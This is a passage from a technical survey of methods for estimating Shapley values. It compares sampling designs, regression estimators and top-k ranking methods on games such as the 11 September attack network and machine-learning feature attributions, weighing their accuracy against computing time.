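| Sentiment of film reviews | 14 | $1.6\times10^{-3}$ | $7.7\times10^{-5}$ | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Image classification | 16 | $5.3\times10^{-4}$ | $3.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ |

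The design's error was 50 to 190 times smaller than that of Leverage SHAP for the tree models but 15 to 21 times larger for the neural networks. In Fumagalli and colleagues' measurements, interactions of order five and above were negligible in the tree models but substantial in the neural networks.

The bias-corrected version reduced the error for image classification to $6.8\times10^{-5}$, but it did worse than the basic design on almost all the other games. This comparison is weak evidence against the correction, because the reported mean, median and quartiles of the corrected errors are identical for each of the two neural networks, which suggests that each figure comes from a single prediction.

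## Which estimator is most accurate for the same computing cost?

Counting evaluations leaves out an estimator's other work, such as shuffling players, building a design or solving a regression. When evaluations are fast, that work can take just as long.

### What each method costs

The table gives the costs for $n$ players. The last column is the smallest number of evaluations that gives every player an estimate when $n=101$. (Since 101 is prime, an orthogonal array needs no null players.)

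| Estimator | Evaluations | Players who use each evaluation | Other work | Smallest budget, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | $n$ per order | 2 | one shuffle per order | 101 |
| Reversed pairs of orders | $2n-1$ per pair | 2 | one shuffle per pair | 201 |
| Structured random sampling | $2n$ per order | 1 | one swap per player and order | about 20,400 |
| Two-stage stratified sampling | 2 per contribution | 1 | variance estimates | about 40,800 |
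| Latin square | $n(n-1)+1$ per square | 2 | a few shuffles per square | 10,101 |
| Component orthogonal array | $n(n-1)^2+1$ per array | 2 | one shuffle per array | 1,010,001 |
| Stratified SVARM | 1 per coalition | all | $n$ running averages | 1,161 |
| Paired regression | 2 per pair of coalitions | all | a regression with $n$ unknowns | 201 |
| Fractional factorial design | fewer than $4n^2-4$ in all | all | building the design | up to 40,800 |

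When players join one at a time, each coalition's worth is used to compute the contributions of two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. Methods that sample single coalitions use each worth for every player, but they are not fifty times as accurate, because a coalition's worth usually varies much more than a marginal contribution does.

With 101 players, 10,000 evaluations are enough for 100 random orders, 50 pairs of an order and its reverse, 5,000 pairs of coalitions, or almost one Latin square. An orthogonal array needs a hundred times as many evaluations. With nine or fewer players, the array needs more evaluations than the game has coalitions, so exact computation is the better choice.

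### Running times when evaluations are fast

Yang and colleagues timed four methods on their airport game with 101 aircraft, using 10,100 to 101,000 orders. The orthogonal array was the fastest, at 14.9 seconds for 10,100 orders. Simple random sampling took 1.14 to 1.39 times as long as the array, Latin squares 1.29 to 1.37 times, and structured random sampling 5.2 to 5.5 times.

The array's advantage over simple random sampling matters only because this game is quick to evaluate. The 10,100 orders pass through about a million coalitions, so the array took about 15 microseconds per evaluation, including all other work. At that speed, shuffling takes noticeable time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the array is faster because it needs only one random draw for all its orders. Simple random sampling took 0.2 to 0.6 milliseconds longer per order. If each evaluation took a millisecond, an order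 would take a tenth of a second, and that difference would be less than 1 per cent.

The timings also depend on the implementation. Generating a Latin square takes far fewer shuffles than drawing the same number of orders independently, yet Latin squares were slower than simple random sampling at nine of the ten sample sizes.

The result for structured random sampling seems to contradict van Campen and colleagues, who described its extra running time as negligible, because the two teams compared it with different versions of simple random sampling. Van Campen and colleagues used the version that Castro Cantalejo and colleagues published in 2009, which needs $2n$ evaluations per order, the same as structured sampling. Yang and colleagues used the improved version, which reuses each coalition's worth and needs only $n$.

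The measured gap between structured and simple sampling was a factor of 3.8 to 4.7. Reusing worths explains a factor of two, so the remaining factor of about two must come from other work, probably the separate swap for every player in every order.

The extra running time cancels most of what structured sampling gains in accuracy. For the costliest aircraft, balancing positions removes about four fifths of the variance, but structured sampling takes about four times as long per order. It is therefore hardly more accurate than simple random sampling for the same running time, even in a game that suits it. Latin squares keep most of their gain when compared at equal running time.

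Evaluations are much slower in the worm's nervous system, where a coalition is worth 1 if its nerve cells form a connected network and 0 otherwise. The smallest array needs about 22 million evaluations, so the estimated running time of two days implies about 8 milliseconds each. At that speed, the number of evaluations determines the running time.

### Other ways to spread out the orders

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) first compares the methods known at the time. Each game is a prediction by boosted decision trees, and the players are the model's inputs, which number from 8 to 107 across the six data sets. It measures the mean squared error against the exact values for ten predictions per data set and repeats each test 25 times.

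The methods were simple random sampling, reversed pairs of orders, two-stage stratified sampling and two versions of a method based on work by Guillermo Owen. In Owen's approach, each player other than $i$ joins a coalition with probability $q$, and player $i$'s Shapley value is the average, over all $q$ from 0 to 1, of $i$'s expected contribution to that coalition. The program estimates this expected contribution at evenly spaced values of $q$.

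Reversed pairs had the lowest error on all six data sets. Stratified sampling needs at least $2n^2$ marginal contributions, which ruled it out for the games with 90 and 107 players. The comparison counts marginal contributions, but stratified sampling and Owen's method generally need two evaluations for each one, while sampling whole orders needs only one. Reversed pairs would therefore lead those two methods by more at equal numbers of evaluations.

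This result differs from the tests on airport and bankruptcy games in *Assessing Antithetic Sampling for Approximating Shapley, Banzhaf, and Owen Values*, where stratified sampling did better than reversal. The difference probably comes from the games. Decision tree predictions depend mostly on interactions among a few players, and reversal removes all the error from pairwise interactions. In an airport game, a player's position in the sampled ordering has a large effect on its marginal contribution.

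The study then tests four new ways to choose orders:

- Kernel herding measures the similarity of two orders as $e^{-4x}$, where $x$ is the share of player pairs that the two orders arrange differently. At each step, it draws 25 random orders and keeps the one least similar to those already chosen.
- Sequential Bayesian quadrature uses the same measure but also gives the chosen orders unequal weights.
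- Orthogonal spherical codes represent orders as points on a sphere, with each order opposite its reverse. The method draws $n-1$ random directions at right angles to each other and turns each direction and its opposite into orders, which gives $2(n-1)$ orders.
- Sobol points are an evenly spread sequence used in numerical integration. The method maps them to the sphere and from there to orders.

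The three-player game shows how spherical codes work. Suppose the first direction is (0.3, −1.2, 0.9). Sorting the players by their coordinates, from lowest to highest, gives the order (2, 1, 3), and the opposite direction gives the reverse, (3, 1, 2). A second direction, at right angles to the first, is (2.1, −0.6, −1.5). It gives the order (3, 2, 1), and its opposite gives (1, 2, 3). Together, the four orders give estimates of 4, 3.5 and 2.5, compared with true values of 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83.

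With three players, two directions at right angles always produce two different reversed pairs. The total squared error is then always 0.17, half the average for two reversed pairs drawn independently. (Any two different reversed pairs pass through all seven coalitions, so exact computation would cost no more.)

Kernel herding and Bayesian quadrature were the most accurate methods for the games with 8 and 10 players, but exact computation takes only 255 evaluations with 8 players and 1,023 with 10. With 90 and 107 players, both were less accurate than reversed pairs. Sobol points were less accurate than reversed pairs on four of the six data sets. With few orders, spherical codes were about as accurate as reversed pairs, and they became more accurate on all six data sets as the number of orders grew.

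The last test was to explain a neural network's classification of eight photographs, each cut into 256 tiles. With 100 orders, Sobol points had the lowest error on all eight, and the other new methods were not clearly better than reversed pairs. The exact values could not be computed, so the study measured error against the average of 25 runs. Its error figures therefore show how much the estimates vary between runs, but not whether they are biased.

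The study also computes a worst-case error bound that does not depend on the game. For 1,000 orders of 10 players, the bound is 0.013 with kernel herding and 0.027 with reversed pairs. For 200 players, it is 0.023 with spherical codes and 0.027 with reversed pairs. Spreading the orders more evenly reduces the bound only slightly when they are a tiny fraction of all possible orders.

### Regression and models with interactions

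Fumagalli and colleagues compared several estimators that use each evaluation for all players, including their own, OddSHAP. It works in three steps:

1. Evaluate a sample of coalitions together with their complements, drawn with leverage probabilities.
2. Fit boosted decision trees to the sample and use them to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of players, the only ones that affect Shapley values.
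3. Fit a regression with one term for each player and one for each selected interaction, and compute the Shapley values of the fitted function exactly.

OddSHAP's regression has one term for every ten evaluations. With 101 players and 11,126 evaluations, it can include 1,012 interactions, out of 166,650 possible three-way interactions and many more of higher order. With fewer than $10n$ evaluations, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

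The tests covered 30 predictions for each of eight models, with about 75 to 115 evaluations per player. The table shows each estimator's mean squared error relative to that of Leverage SHAP, the paired regression without interactions. "Corrected trees" refers to the estimator by Witter and colleagues that fits trees and then estimates the residual by sampling.

| Game | Players | Random orders | SVARM | Corrected trees | OddSHAP |
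|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (neural network) | 14 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| House prices | 15 | 16 | 97 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Images (neural network) | 16 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 3.4 | 109 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic data, IL60 | 60 | 5.0 | 85 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic data, CG60 | 60 | 5.6 | 39 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 5.6 | 65 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
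| Crime | 101 | 3.6 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Leverage SHAP was more accurate than random orders in every game, by a factor of 3.4 to 16. The random orders appear to follow the 2009 method, which does not reverse them, while Leverage SHAP uses complementary pairs. Reversing the orders might have narrowed the gap.

OddSHAP was the most accurate of these methods in the six games based on tree models, partly because it finds interactions using trees, which suit those games. For the two neural networks, corrected trees were slightly more accurate. On the breast cancer data, the fractional factorial design's error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's.

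With 10,000 evaluations, adding interactions to the regression reduced the error by at least a factor of 6, and by a factor of 62 on the breast cancer data. Adding too many increased the error again because the regression fitted noise.

### Learning which coalitions to sample

EASE, the estimator by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses 20 per cent of its evaluations for a pilot sample. It fits a simple function to the pilot coalitions and measures how far their worths are from the fit. It then applies Neyman's rule to these errors, drawing coalitions more often from the sizes where the errors matter most for the Shapley values. Finally, it fits the function again to one part of the new sample, uses the other part to correct it, swaps the two parts and averages the results.

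Liu and colleagues compared EASE with three competitors, each time giving it the competitor's type of function, to separate the effect of the sampling probabilities and the fitting criterion from that of a better function. The competitors were regression adjustment with an additive function, a method that kept separate averages for each player and coalition size, and a regression with all pairwise interactions. The games were sums of unanimity games with 40 players.

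In the games where single players and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variance of the coefficients, EASE was more accurate than each competitor at every budget. Its lead over regression adjustment shrank as that share rose to one half and three quarters. When the fit explains nearly everything, better sampling can improve little. Each result comes from ten runs of a single game, so another random game might give a different margin.

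The six realistic games had budgets of up to 200 evaluations per player. In two of them, the players were the 50 US states. Each state supplied data on 500 people, and a coalition's worth measured how well a model trained on the coalition's data predicted incomes in Pennsylvania. The other four games were used to explain predictions of a neural network for images (16 players) and of random forests for breast cancer, health and crime data (30, 79 and 101 players).

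EASE with a nearly additive function had the lowest error in all six games over most of the range. The gains were clearest for the two games with states and for the images. Its lead over regression adjustment was smaller in the random forest games.

Exact values were not available for the games with states, so Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with those from Li and Yu's estimator after 4,000 evaluations per player. That is 20 times the largest budget they tested, so these reference values have about a twentieth of the squared error of the same estimator at that budget. The error in the reference values adds roughly the same amount to every method's measured error and hides some of the difference between the best methods.

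EASE and OddSHAP can be compared indirectly through regression adjustment, which appears in both sets of tests. EASE did better than regression adjustment in all six of its games, and OddSHAP did better in six of eight. These results are hard to compare because regression adjustment used boosted trees in the OddSHAP tests and an additive function in the matched tests of EASE. OddSHAP's large gains came from games with strong interactions that trees can find. EASE improves the sampling for whatever function the user chooses, so the two methods could be combined.

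### Arrays and Latin squares compared with regression

The following table shows which kinds of estimator each study tested.

| Study | Random orders | Reversed or spread-out orders | Stratified by position or size | Latin squares and arrays | Regression | Fit with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
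| Fumagalli and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

None of these four studies compares arrays or Latin squares with paired regression. Besides the airport game, Yang and colleagues tested the designs on the network of 69 people, using about 5,000 to 25,000 orders and 300 repeats. They treated an estimate from 22.4 million random orders as the true values. The array had the lowest squared error, followed by Latin squares and structured sampling, and simple random sampling had the highest variance. For the worm's nervous system, Latin squares were more accurate than simple random sampling.

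We can compare the estimators on simple games using the formulas from the earlier sections. The table gives the total squared error over 101 players, multiplied by the number of evaluations. The regression figures assume a large sample drawn with leverage probabilities.

| Game | Random orders | Reversed pairs | Latin squares | Array | Paired regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 if two given players are both present | 50 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
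| Bonus of 1 if three given players are all present | 67 | 33 | 27 | 6.7 | 17 |
| Majority vote | 99 | 198 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| One runway that every aircraft needs, at a cost of 1 | 99 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 321 |

In the second row, each of the three players adds 1 only if the other two have already joined, so each player's contribution has a variance of 2/9. Of this variance, 60 per cent comes from the positions of single players, 30 per cent from the positions of pairs and 10 per cent from all three together. A Latin square removes the single-player part, and an orthogonal array also removes the pair part.

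For this bonus, the array is 2.5 times as accurate as paired regression for the same number of evaluations. But the array needs at least a million evaluations, while regression needs only 201. Below a million, the remaining options are regression and Latin squares, and regression is 1.6 times as accurate. These ratios also hold on average for a game with many such bonuses if their signs are random. A method such as OddSHAP can be more accurate than all of them if it finds the right interactions and includes them in its regression.

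Latin squares are the better choice in the last two games, where a player's contribution depends only on its position. One square of 10,101 evaluations gives the exact values. With the same number of evaluations, paired regression has a typical error per player of 0.0087 in the majority vote, nearly as large as the true value of 0.0099, and 0.018 in the runway game, almost twice the true value.

Subtracting a suitable function of coalition size, as described earlier, would also remove this error. If average contributions in a few random orders differ greatly between positions, Latin squares or this subtraction will help.

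### When is careful sampling worth the extra time?

Suppose a simple method needs $M$ evaluations of $t$ seconds each. A more careful method reaches the same accuracy with a fraction $f$ of the evaluations but spends $c$ extra seconds on each. It is faster if $f(t+c)<t$, or

$$t>\frac{f}{1-f}\,c.$$

A method that halves the number of evaluations saves time if an evaluation takes longer than the extra work the method adds to each one. If the method cuts the number by only 10 per cent, an evaluation must take more than nine times as long as the extra work.

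The timings in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* give the extra work for several ways of choosing orders:

| Method | Players | Orders | Extra time per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol points | 256 | 100 | 0.002 ms |
| Spherical codes | 256 | 100 | 0.009 ms |
| Kernel herding | 256 | 100 | 0.12 ms |
| Bayesian quadrature | 256 | 100 | 0.24 ms |
| Kernel herding | 200 | 1,000 | 1.2 ms |

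The time kernel herding takes grows with the square of the number of orders, because it compares each candidate with every order already chosen. For the photographs, one evaluation of the neural network took about 1.6 milliseconds, so kernel herding added only about 8 per cent to the running time. The extra time would be worthwhile for a real gain in accuracy, but kernel herding was not clearly more accurate than reversed pairs.

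OddSHAP's extra work also grows with the budget. With $m$ evaluations, its regression takes about $m^3/200$ multiplications. On a computer that performs ten billion per second, this takes 0.05 milliseconds per evaluation for $m=10{,}000$ and 5 milliseconds for $m=100{,}000$, plus the time to fit the trees. In the CG60 game, OddSHAP had a quarter of Leverage SHAP's error, so Leverage SHAP would need about four times as many evaluations to match it.

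With $f=1/4$, OddSHAP is faster if an evaluation takes more than a third as long as the extra work, which is about 0.02 milliseconds at the smaller budget and 1.7 milliseconds at the larger one. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of interactions when the budget is large. When they timed the methods with one-millisecond evaluations, the results were much the same as at equal numbers of evaluations.

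EASE has two rounds of sampling, so its extra work is small. In the three games that Liu and colleagues timed, evaluations took up most of the running time, and EASE took about as long as the other methods.

Choosing each coalition based on all earlier results takes much more computation. Liu and colleagues mention ShaplEIG, which does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the worth of unseen coalitions and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After every evaluation, ShaplEIG updates the model and picks the coalition expected to give the most information about the Shapley values.

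Bayesian quadrature uses similar mathematics, so its measured times roughly indicate how long adaptive sampling takes to choose each sample. It took 6 to 42 seconds to choose 100 orders, or 0.06 to 0.4 seconds each. Each order requires $n$ evaluations, while each coalition requires only one. If choosing a coalition takes about as long as choosing an order, and adaptive sampling halves the number of evaluations, it saves time only if an evaluation takes longer than 0.06 to 0.4 seconds. This threshold rises with the budget, because each update takes longer as the model accumulates data.

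Choosing coalitions one at a time is worthwhile when each evaluation is slow, as when running a climate model or retraining a large statistical model, but usually not when an evaluation is a single neural network prediction. It also prevents the user from running many evaluations in parallel. On a hundred machines, a method that needs twice as many evaluations but can choose all its coalitions in advance may finish much sooner.

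## How are errors in ranking the players measured?

Many users of the Shapley value only want to know which players rank highest. For example, an intelligence service that can watch ten people needs to identify the ten most important members of a network. Squared error alone doesn't determine whether an estimator ranks the players correctly, because the ranking also depends on how far apart their values are. Even a small error can change the order of players with close values, while a large one may leave the order unchanged if the values are far apart.

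### Three measures of a ranking

The top-k error rate is the share of the k players with the highest estimated Shapley values that are not among the k players with the highest true values. It ignores the order within the k players and the size of any mistake.

Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings. It equals the number of pairs of players that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number that they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

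The inclusion–exclusion error measures how far the true values of wrongly placed players are from the borderline, which is the k-th highest true value $\phi_{k^*}$. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which every player named in the top k has a true value of at least $\phi_{k^*}-\varepsilon$ and every other player has a true value of at most $\phi_{k^*}+\varepsilon$. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, credit the measure to Kariyappa and colleagues (2024).

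The measures can give conflicting results, as the three-player game shows. Its true Shapley values are 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83, so the correct ranking is 1, 2, 3. The table gives each measure's scores for three sets of estimates from earlier sections.

| Estimates for players 1, 2, 3 | Ranking | Tau | Top-1 error rate | Inclusion–exclusion error, k = 1 | Top-2 error rate | Inclusion–exclusion error, k = 2 |
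|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three random orders: 3, 3.33, 3.67 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| An order and its reverse: 3.5, 4, 2.5 | 2, 1, 3 | 1/3 | 100% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured sampling, rescaled: 4, 2.86, 3.14 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

The last two rankings have the same tau because each has one pair of players in the wrong order. A user who wants the best player would prefer the last ranking, and a user who wants the best two would prefer the middle one. The top-1 error rate is the same for the first two rankings, although naming player 3 as the best loses 1 in true value and naming player 2 loses only 0.5.

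Tau also becomes less sensitive to any single mistake as the number of players $n$ grows, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes it by $4/(n(n-1))$. *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns* (Ackölf and Sparks, 2026) uses tau in ranking seven families of semiconductors, where a swap changes it by 0.095. With 69 players the change is 0.00085, whether the two neighbours have nearly equal values or one is worth ten times as much as the other.

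Some users design a measure for their own purpose. *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) compares top-five lists of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. Its measure adds up a penalty for every member who leaves the original top five and every member who enters it. The penalty is 1 for losing the first-ranked member and 1/5 for losing the fifth. For a newcomer, it is 1/14 if he was originally sixth and 1 if he was last. A random ranking scores 4.18 on average. Like the top-k error rate, the measure ignores changes of order within the top five.

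### How many orders separate two players?

Suppose player $i$ has a higher Shapley value than player $j$, and the gap is $\Delta=\phi_i-\phi_j$. An estimator that averages over $m$ random orders estimates the gap with variance $\sigma_{ij}^2/m$, where $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two players' contributions in one order. The gap equals $z$ standard errors when

$$m=\frac{z^2\sigma_{ij}^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

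With $z=1.96$, the two players are ranked wrongly in about 2.5 per cent of samples. Showing from the sample itself that the ranking is right takes a larger sample, because at this size a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap includes zero in half of all samples. Excluding zero in 80 per cent of samples takes about twice as many sampled orders.

The variance of the difference depends on how the two players' contributions vary together:

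$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\operatorname{Cov}.$$

In the three-player game, players 1 and 3 each have a variance of 6.47 per order. The difference between their contributions has a variance of 25.7, so it takes 99 orders to separate them. If their contributions were unrelated, the variance would be 12.9 and 50 orders would be enough, but player 1 tends to add a lot when player 3 adds little. Players 1 and 2 are half as far apart in Shapley value, but the difference between their contributions has a variance of only 6.9, so separating them takes about as many orders, 106.

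If every estimate lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, any two players whose values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ are ranked correctly, and the inclusion–exclusion error is at most $2\varepsilon$ for every k. Bounds on the error of every estimate are usually far too cautious to be useful for ranking. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sentences of a text so that a language model has to read only the most useful ones. If worths lie between 0 and $B$, its error bound for all sentences at once is the same as Jansma's with a range of $2B$. For texts of about ten sentences it uses 50 orders, which gives a bound of $0.49B$ at 95 per cent confidence. This guarantees that two sentences are ranked correctly only if their values differ by almost $B$, the largest possible worth. The paper's training method aims for a margin of 0.15 between useful and useless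 sentences. With $B=1$, guaranteeing a correct ranking at that margin would take about 2,130 orders.

### The network of the 11 September attacks

The most detailed test of ranking uses the 69-member network of people connected with the attacks. A coalition is worth 1 if its members form a connected network and 0 otherwise. A player can add 1 by connecting separate parts of a coalition, add 0, or add −1 by joining a connected coalition without a link to any of its members.

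Yang and colleagues computed reference values from 22.356 million random orders. The ten highest range from 0.1140 to 0.0949, and the eleventh is 0.0089. These ten values add up to 1.05, more than the whole group's worth of 1, so the other 59 members' values have a negative total. Van Campen and colleagues found that more than half of the members have negative values.

Yang and colleagues compared simple random sampling, structured random sampling, Latin squares and orthogonal arrays. Every run of every method found the correct top ten players, even with the smallest samples, about 5,000 orders.

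The formula shows why that was easy. Contributions are −1, 0 or 1, so the average squared contribution is the probability that the player changes the worth, which is at least the player's Shapley value. So the variance is at least $\phi-\phi^2$, or about 0.10 for the first member and 0.09 for the tenth. The variance of the difference between two members' contributions is roughly the sum of their Shapley values if they rarely both change the worth in the same order and rarely lower it. The table uses this estimate with $z=1.96$. Contributions of −1 would raise the table's numbers, especially in the rows for lower ranks.

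| Ranks | Gap | Orders needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.0860 | 50 |
| 12 and 13 | 0.0042 | 2,900 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0027 | 115,000 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.0007 | 1.8 million |
| 2 and 3 | 0.0006 | 2.4 million |
| 4 and 5 | 0.00006 | 270 million |
| 19 and 20 | 0.000015 | 50 million |

The difficulty of a top-k problem depends mainly on the gap between the Shapley values of the players ranked k and k+1. In this network, finding the top ten takes a few dozen orders, or a few hundred to be confident about all 590 pairs of a top-ten player and a lower-ranked one. Finding the top five takes nearly two million orders.

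Yang and colleagues therefore compared the methods on the top 12 and the top 20, where the gaps at the cutoff are smaller. In both tests, the error rates of the arrays, Latin squares and structured sampling fell to zero faster than those of simple random sampling. The arrays were the most accurate for the top 20. In that test, structured sampling seemed more accurate than Latin squares with the same number of orders, but it took more than twice as long. Yang and colleagues suggest that Latin squares could be more accurate at equal running times. They show the error rates only in a graph.

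### Can a sample serve as the truth?

The reference values also contain errors, because they come from simple random sampling. For ranks 19 and 20, the values are 0.001466 and 0.001451. With 22.356 million orders, the standard error of the difference is at least about 0.000011, so the gap is at most 1.3 standard errors. Even at 1.3 standard errors, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the true order is the opposite. The gap between ranks 4 and 5 is smaller, at about half a standard error. The reference values are therefore precise enough to identify the top ten but not to rank every player, and some correct orderings would lower a tau calculated against them.

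Van Campen and colleagues say their published values come from 10,000 structured orders, which took five minutes, and report that 500,000 orders, which took four hours, gave the same top ten. Their first 15 members are in exactly the same order as in the larger sample by Yang and colleagues, and none of the ten leaders' values differs by more than about 0.0003. This agreement is too close for 10,000 orders. Simple random sampling would give each leader's value a standard error of about 0.003. Balancing the positions would reduce this only to about 0.002, if the game behaves roughly like one in which a coalition needs all ten leaders to be worth anything. The published values fit the run of 500,000 orders much better, since its standard error would be about 0.0003.

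This network does not need a sampled reference. In *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs*, Van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers (2022) compute the exact values for all 69 members in a couple of seconds. Yang and colleagues write that the true values cannot be calculated because $2^{69}$ is too large, but that only rules out methods that go through every coalition.

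Their algorithm covers the network with small overlapping groups, arranged in a tree so that each group separates the parts of the network on either side of it. To count the connected coalitions on one side of a group, the algorithm needs to record only which of a coalition's members are in the group, which of those are already linked to each other, and how many members the coalition has so far. It keeps one count for all coalitions that match on these points and combines the counts along the tree. It then calculates each member's Shapley value from the number of connected coalitions of each size with and without that member.

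The running time grows steeply with the size of the largest group but only as $n^4\log n$ with the number of players $n$. The largest group in the network of the attacks has nine members. Terrorist networks often suit the method because their members limit their contacts to avoid detection. The method does not suit a network in which many people all know each other, because some group must contain all of them.

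With exact values, a researcher could measure the error rates of all four methods without a sampled reference. (The published definitions may differ in one detail: van der Zanden and colleagues give a single player a worth of 0 in the unweighted game, although one person alone is trivially connected. A comparison would have to use the same rule for both.)

Errors in the data can also change a ranking, and more sampling does not reduce them. Husslage and colleagues removed four of the 33 links between the 19 hijackers, as if investigators had missed them. The sixth-ranked hijacker replaced the fifth in the top five, giving a score of 0.27 on their measure. They then added or removed up to four links at random in 1,000 simulations, and also varied the weights for each hijacker's importance and each link's strength. In all but one case, the ranking stayed much closer to the original than a random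 ranking would. Even so, a missing link can change a position that sampling error would not have put in doubt.

### The nervous system of a worm

Yang and colleagues also measured ranking errors for the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. They analysed the larger of two separate networks, which has 279 of the 299 neurons in their data. Arrays and structured sampling were too slow for a network of this size, so they compared only Latin squares and simple random sampling. They measured the top-5 error rate at five sample sizes, with 90 repetitions of each, and Latin squares had lower error rates.

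The top-5 error rate in a single run can only be a multiple of 20 per cent, so comparing methods requires averages over many runs. If half of the runs have one neuron wrong and the rest have none wrong, the average over 90 runs has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is small enough to show a clear difference between two methods. As with the 69-member network, the number of orders needed depends on the gap at the border, here between the fifth and sixth neurons.

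### Sampling to find the top k

An estimator designed for ranking should make the gap between two players easy to estimate, even if it estimates each player's value no better than before. Kolpaczki and colleagues do this by comparing all players against the same coalition. Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), repeats these steps:

1. Pick a size from 0 to $n$ with equal probability, then a random coalition $S$ of that size.
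2. For each player outside $S$, compute how much the worth rises when that player joins.
3. For each member of $S$, compute how much the worth falls when that player leaves.
4. Update each player's average with the result.

Each round gives every player one marginal contribution and takes $n+1$ evaluations, slightly more than a random order takes. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased.

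In the three-player game, suppose $S$ is {1, 3}, which is worth 7. Player 1 gets $7-0=7$, because player 3 alone is worth 0. Player 2 gets $10-7=3$, and player 3 gets $7-1=6$. The contributions add up to 16 instead of 10, so the method does not satisfy efficiency.

The players' contributions in a CMCS round tend to rise and fall together, so the variance of the difference between players 1 and 3 is 8.7 per round, compared with 25.7 for a random order. A round takes four evaluations here and an order takes three, so CMCS needs less than half as many evaluations to estimate the difference with the same precision.

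The gain can be larger in games where several players are all needed. Suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it contains ten particular players and 0 otherwise. In a random order, only the last of the ten to arrive contributes 1, so any two of them have different contributions in 1/5 of orders. In CMCS, all ten contribute 1 if $S$ contains all of them, which has probability 1/11. If $S$ contains exactly nine, which also has probability 1/11, only the missing player contributes 1. Any two of the ten therefore have different contributions in 1/55 of rounds. The variance of their difference is 11 times smaller than with random orders, although each player's own variance is unchanged.

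The leaders of the 69-member network have values close to the 0.1 that each player has in this game. If the network behaves like this game, about 10,000 rounds of CMCS might separate ranks 1 and 2, instead of 115,000 random orders. But CMCS would be no better than random orders at separating the tenth member from the eleventh, because a player whom no coalition needs always adds 0 in this game, and comparing a leader with such a player gives the same variance under both methods.

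Greedy CMCS also stops using evaluations on players whose place is already clear. After some initial rounds, it pairs each player currently in the top k with each player outside it and estimates the probability that the two should be swapped. It then samples mainly from the doubtful pairs, again using one coalition for all the selected players.

### Accuracy on all players and accuracy on the top k

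Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the methods on ten games with 10 to 20 players. In each game, the players were the inputs to a machine-learning model. In seven games, a coalition's worth was the accuracy of a model trained on only the coalition's inputs. In the other three, it was a single prediction. They computed the exact Shapley values in advance and averaged the errors over 1,000 runs.

Adding the features of CMCS one at a time showed how each affected the inclusion–exclusion error. Sampling the players' contributions independently gave the largest error. Using coalitions of the same size for all players reduced it, and using the same coalition reduced it further. The largest improvement came from reusing that coalition's worth, which almost doubled the number of contributions per evaluation. Choosing the players selectively then halved the error at larger budgets.

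CMCS had about the same mean squared error as random orders, as the theory predicts, but a much lower inclusion–exclusion error. Squared error depends only on the variance of each player's estimate, whereas ranking errors also depend on the covariances between estimates. A method's mean squared error is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it finds the top k players.

The effect does not reverse every comparison. KernelSHAP and Stratified SVARM were the top two methods on both measures, but in a different order. With k = 3, Greedy CMCS was mostly about as accurate as KernelSHAP, while Stratified SVARM was more accurate than both in the games based on retrained models. With a fixed budget, Greedy CMCS was often the most accurate when k was close to half the number of players.

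### Rankings with a guarantee

With a fixed sampling budget, the user can't be sure the ranking is right. SHAP@k, a method by Kariyappa and colleagues, instead samples until it can bound the error. After an initial sample, it calculates a confidence interval for every player. It then finds the player in the current top $k$ and the player outside it whose intervals overlap most, samples both again, and repeats until no overlap exceeds a chosen $\varepsilon$. If the estimates are normally distributed, the inclusion–exclusion error is then at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

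Kolpaczki and colleagues combined this stopping rule with their own sampling and called the result CMCS@K. The table shows the average number of evaluations before stopping for five of the ten games, with k = 5, $\varepsilon=0.0005$ and $\delta=0.01$.

| Game | Players | Non-empty coalitions | SHAP@k with random orders | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10 | 1,023 | 3,723 | 2,976 | 4,593 |
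| Census income | 14 | 16,383 | 38,998 | 30,995 | 39,071 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 14 | 16,383 | 626,346 | 568,261 | 447,252 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 65,535 | 15,124 | 12,000 | 16,260 |
| German credit | 20 | 1,048,575 | 21,939 | 16,437 | 22,327 |

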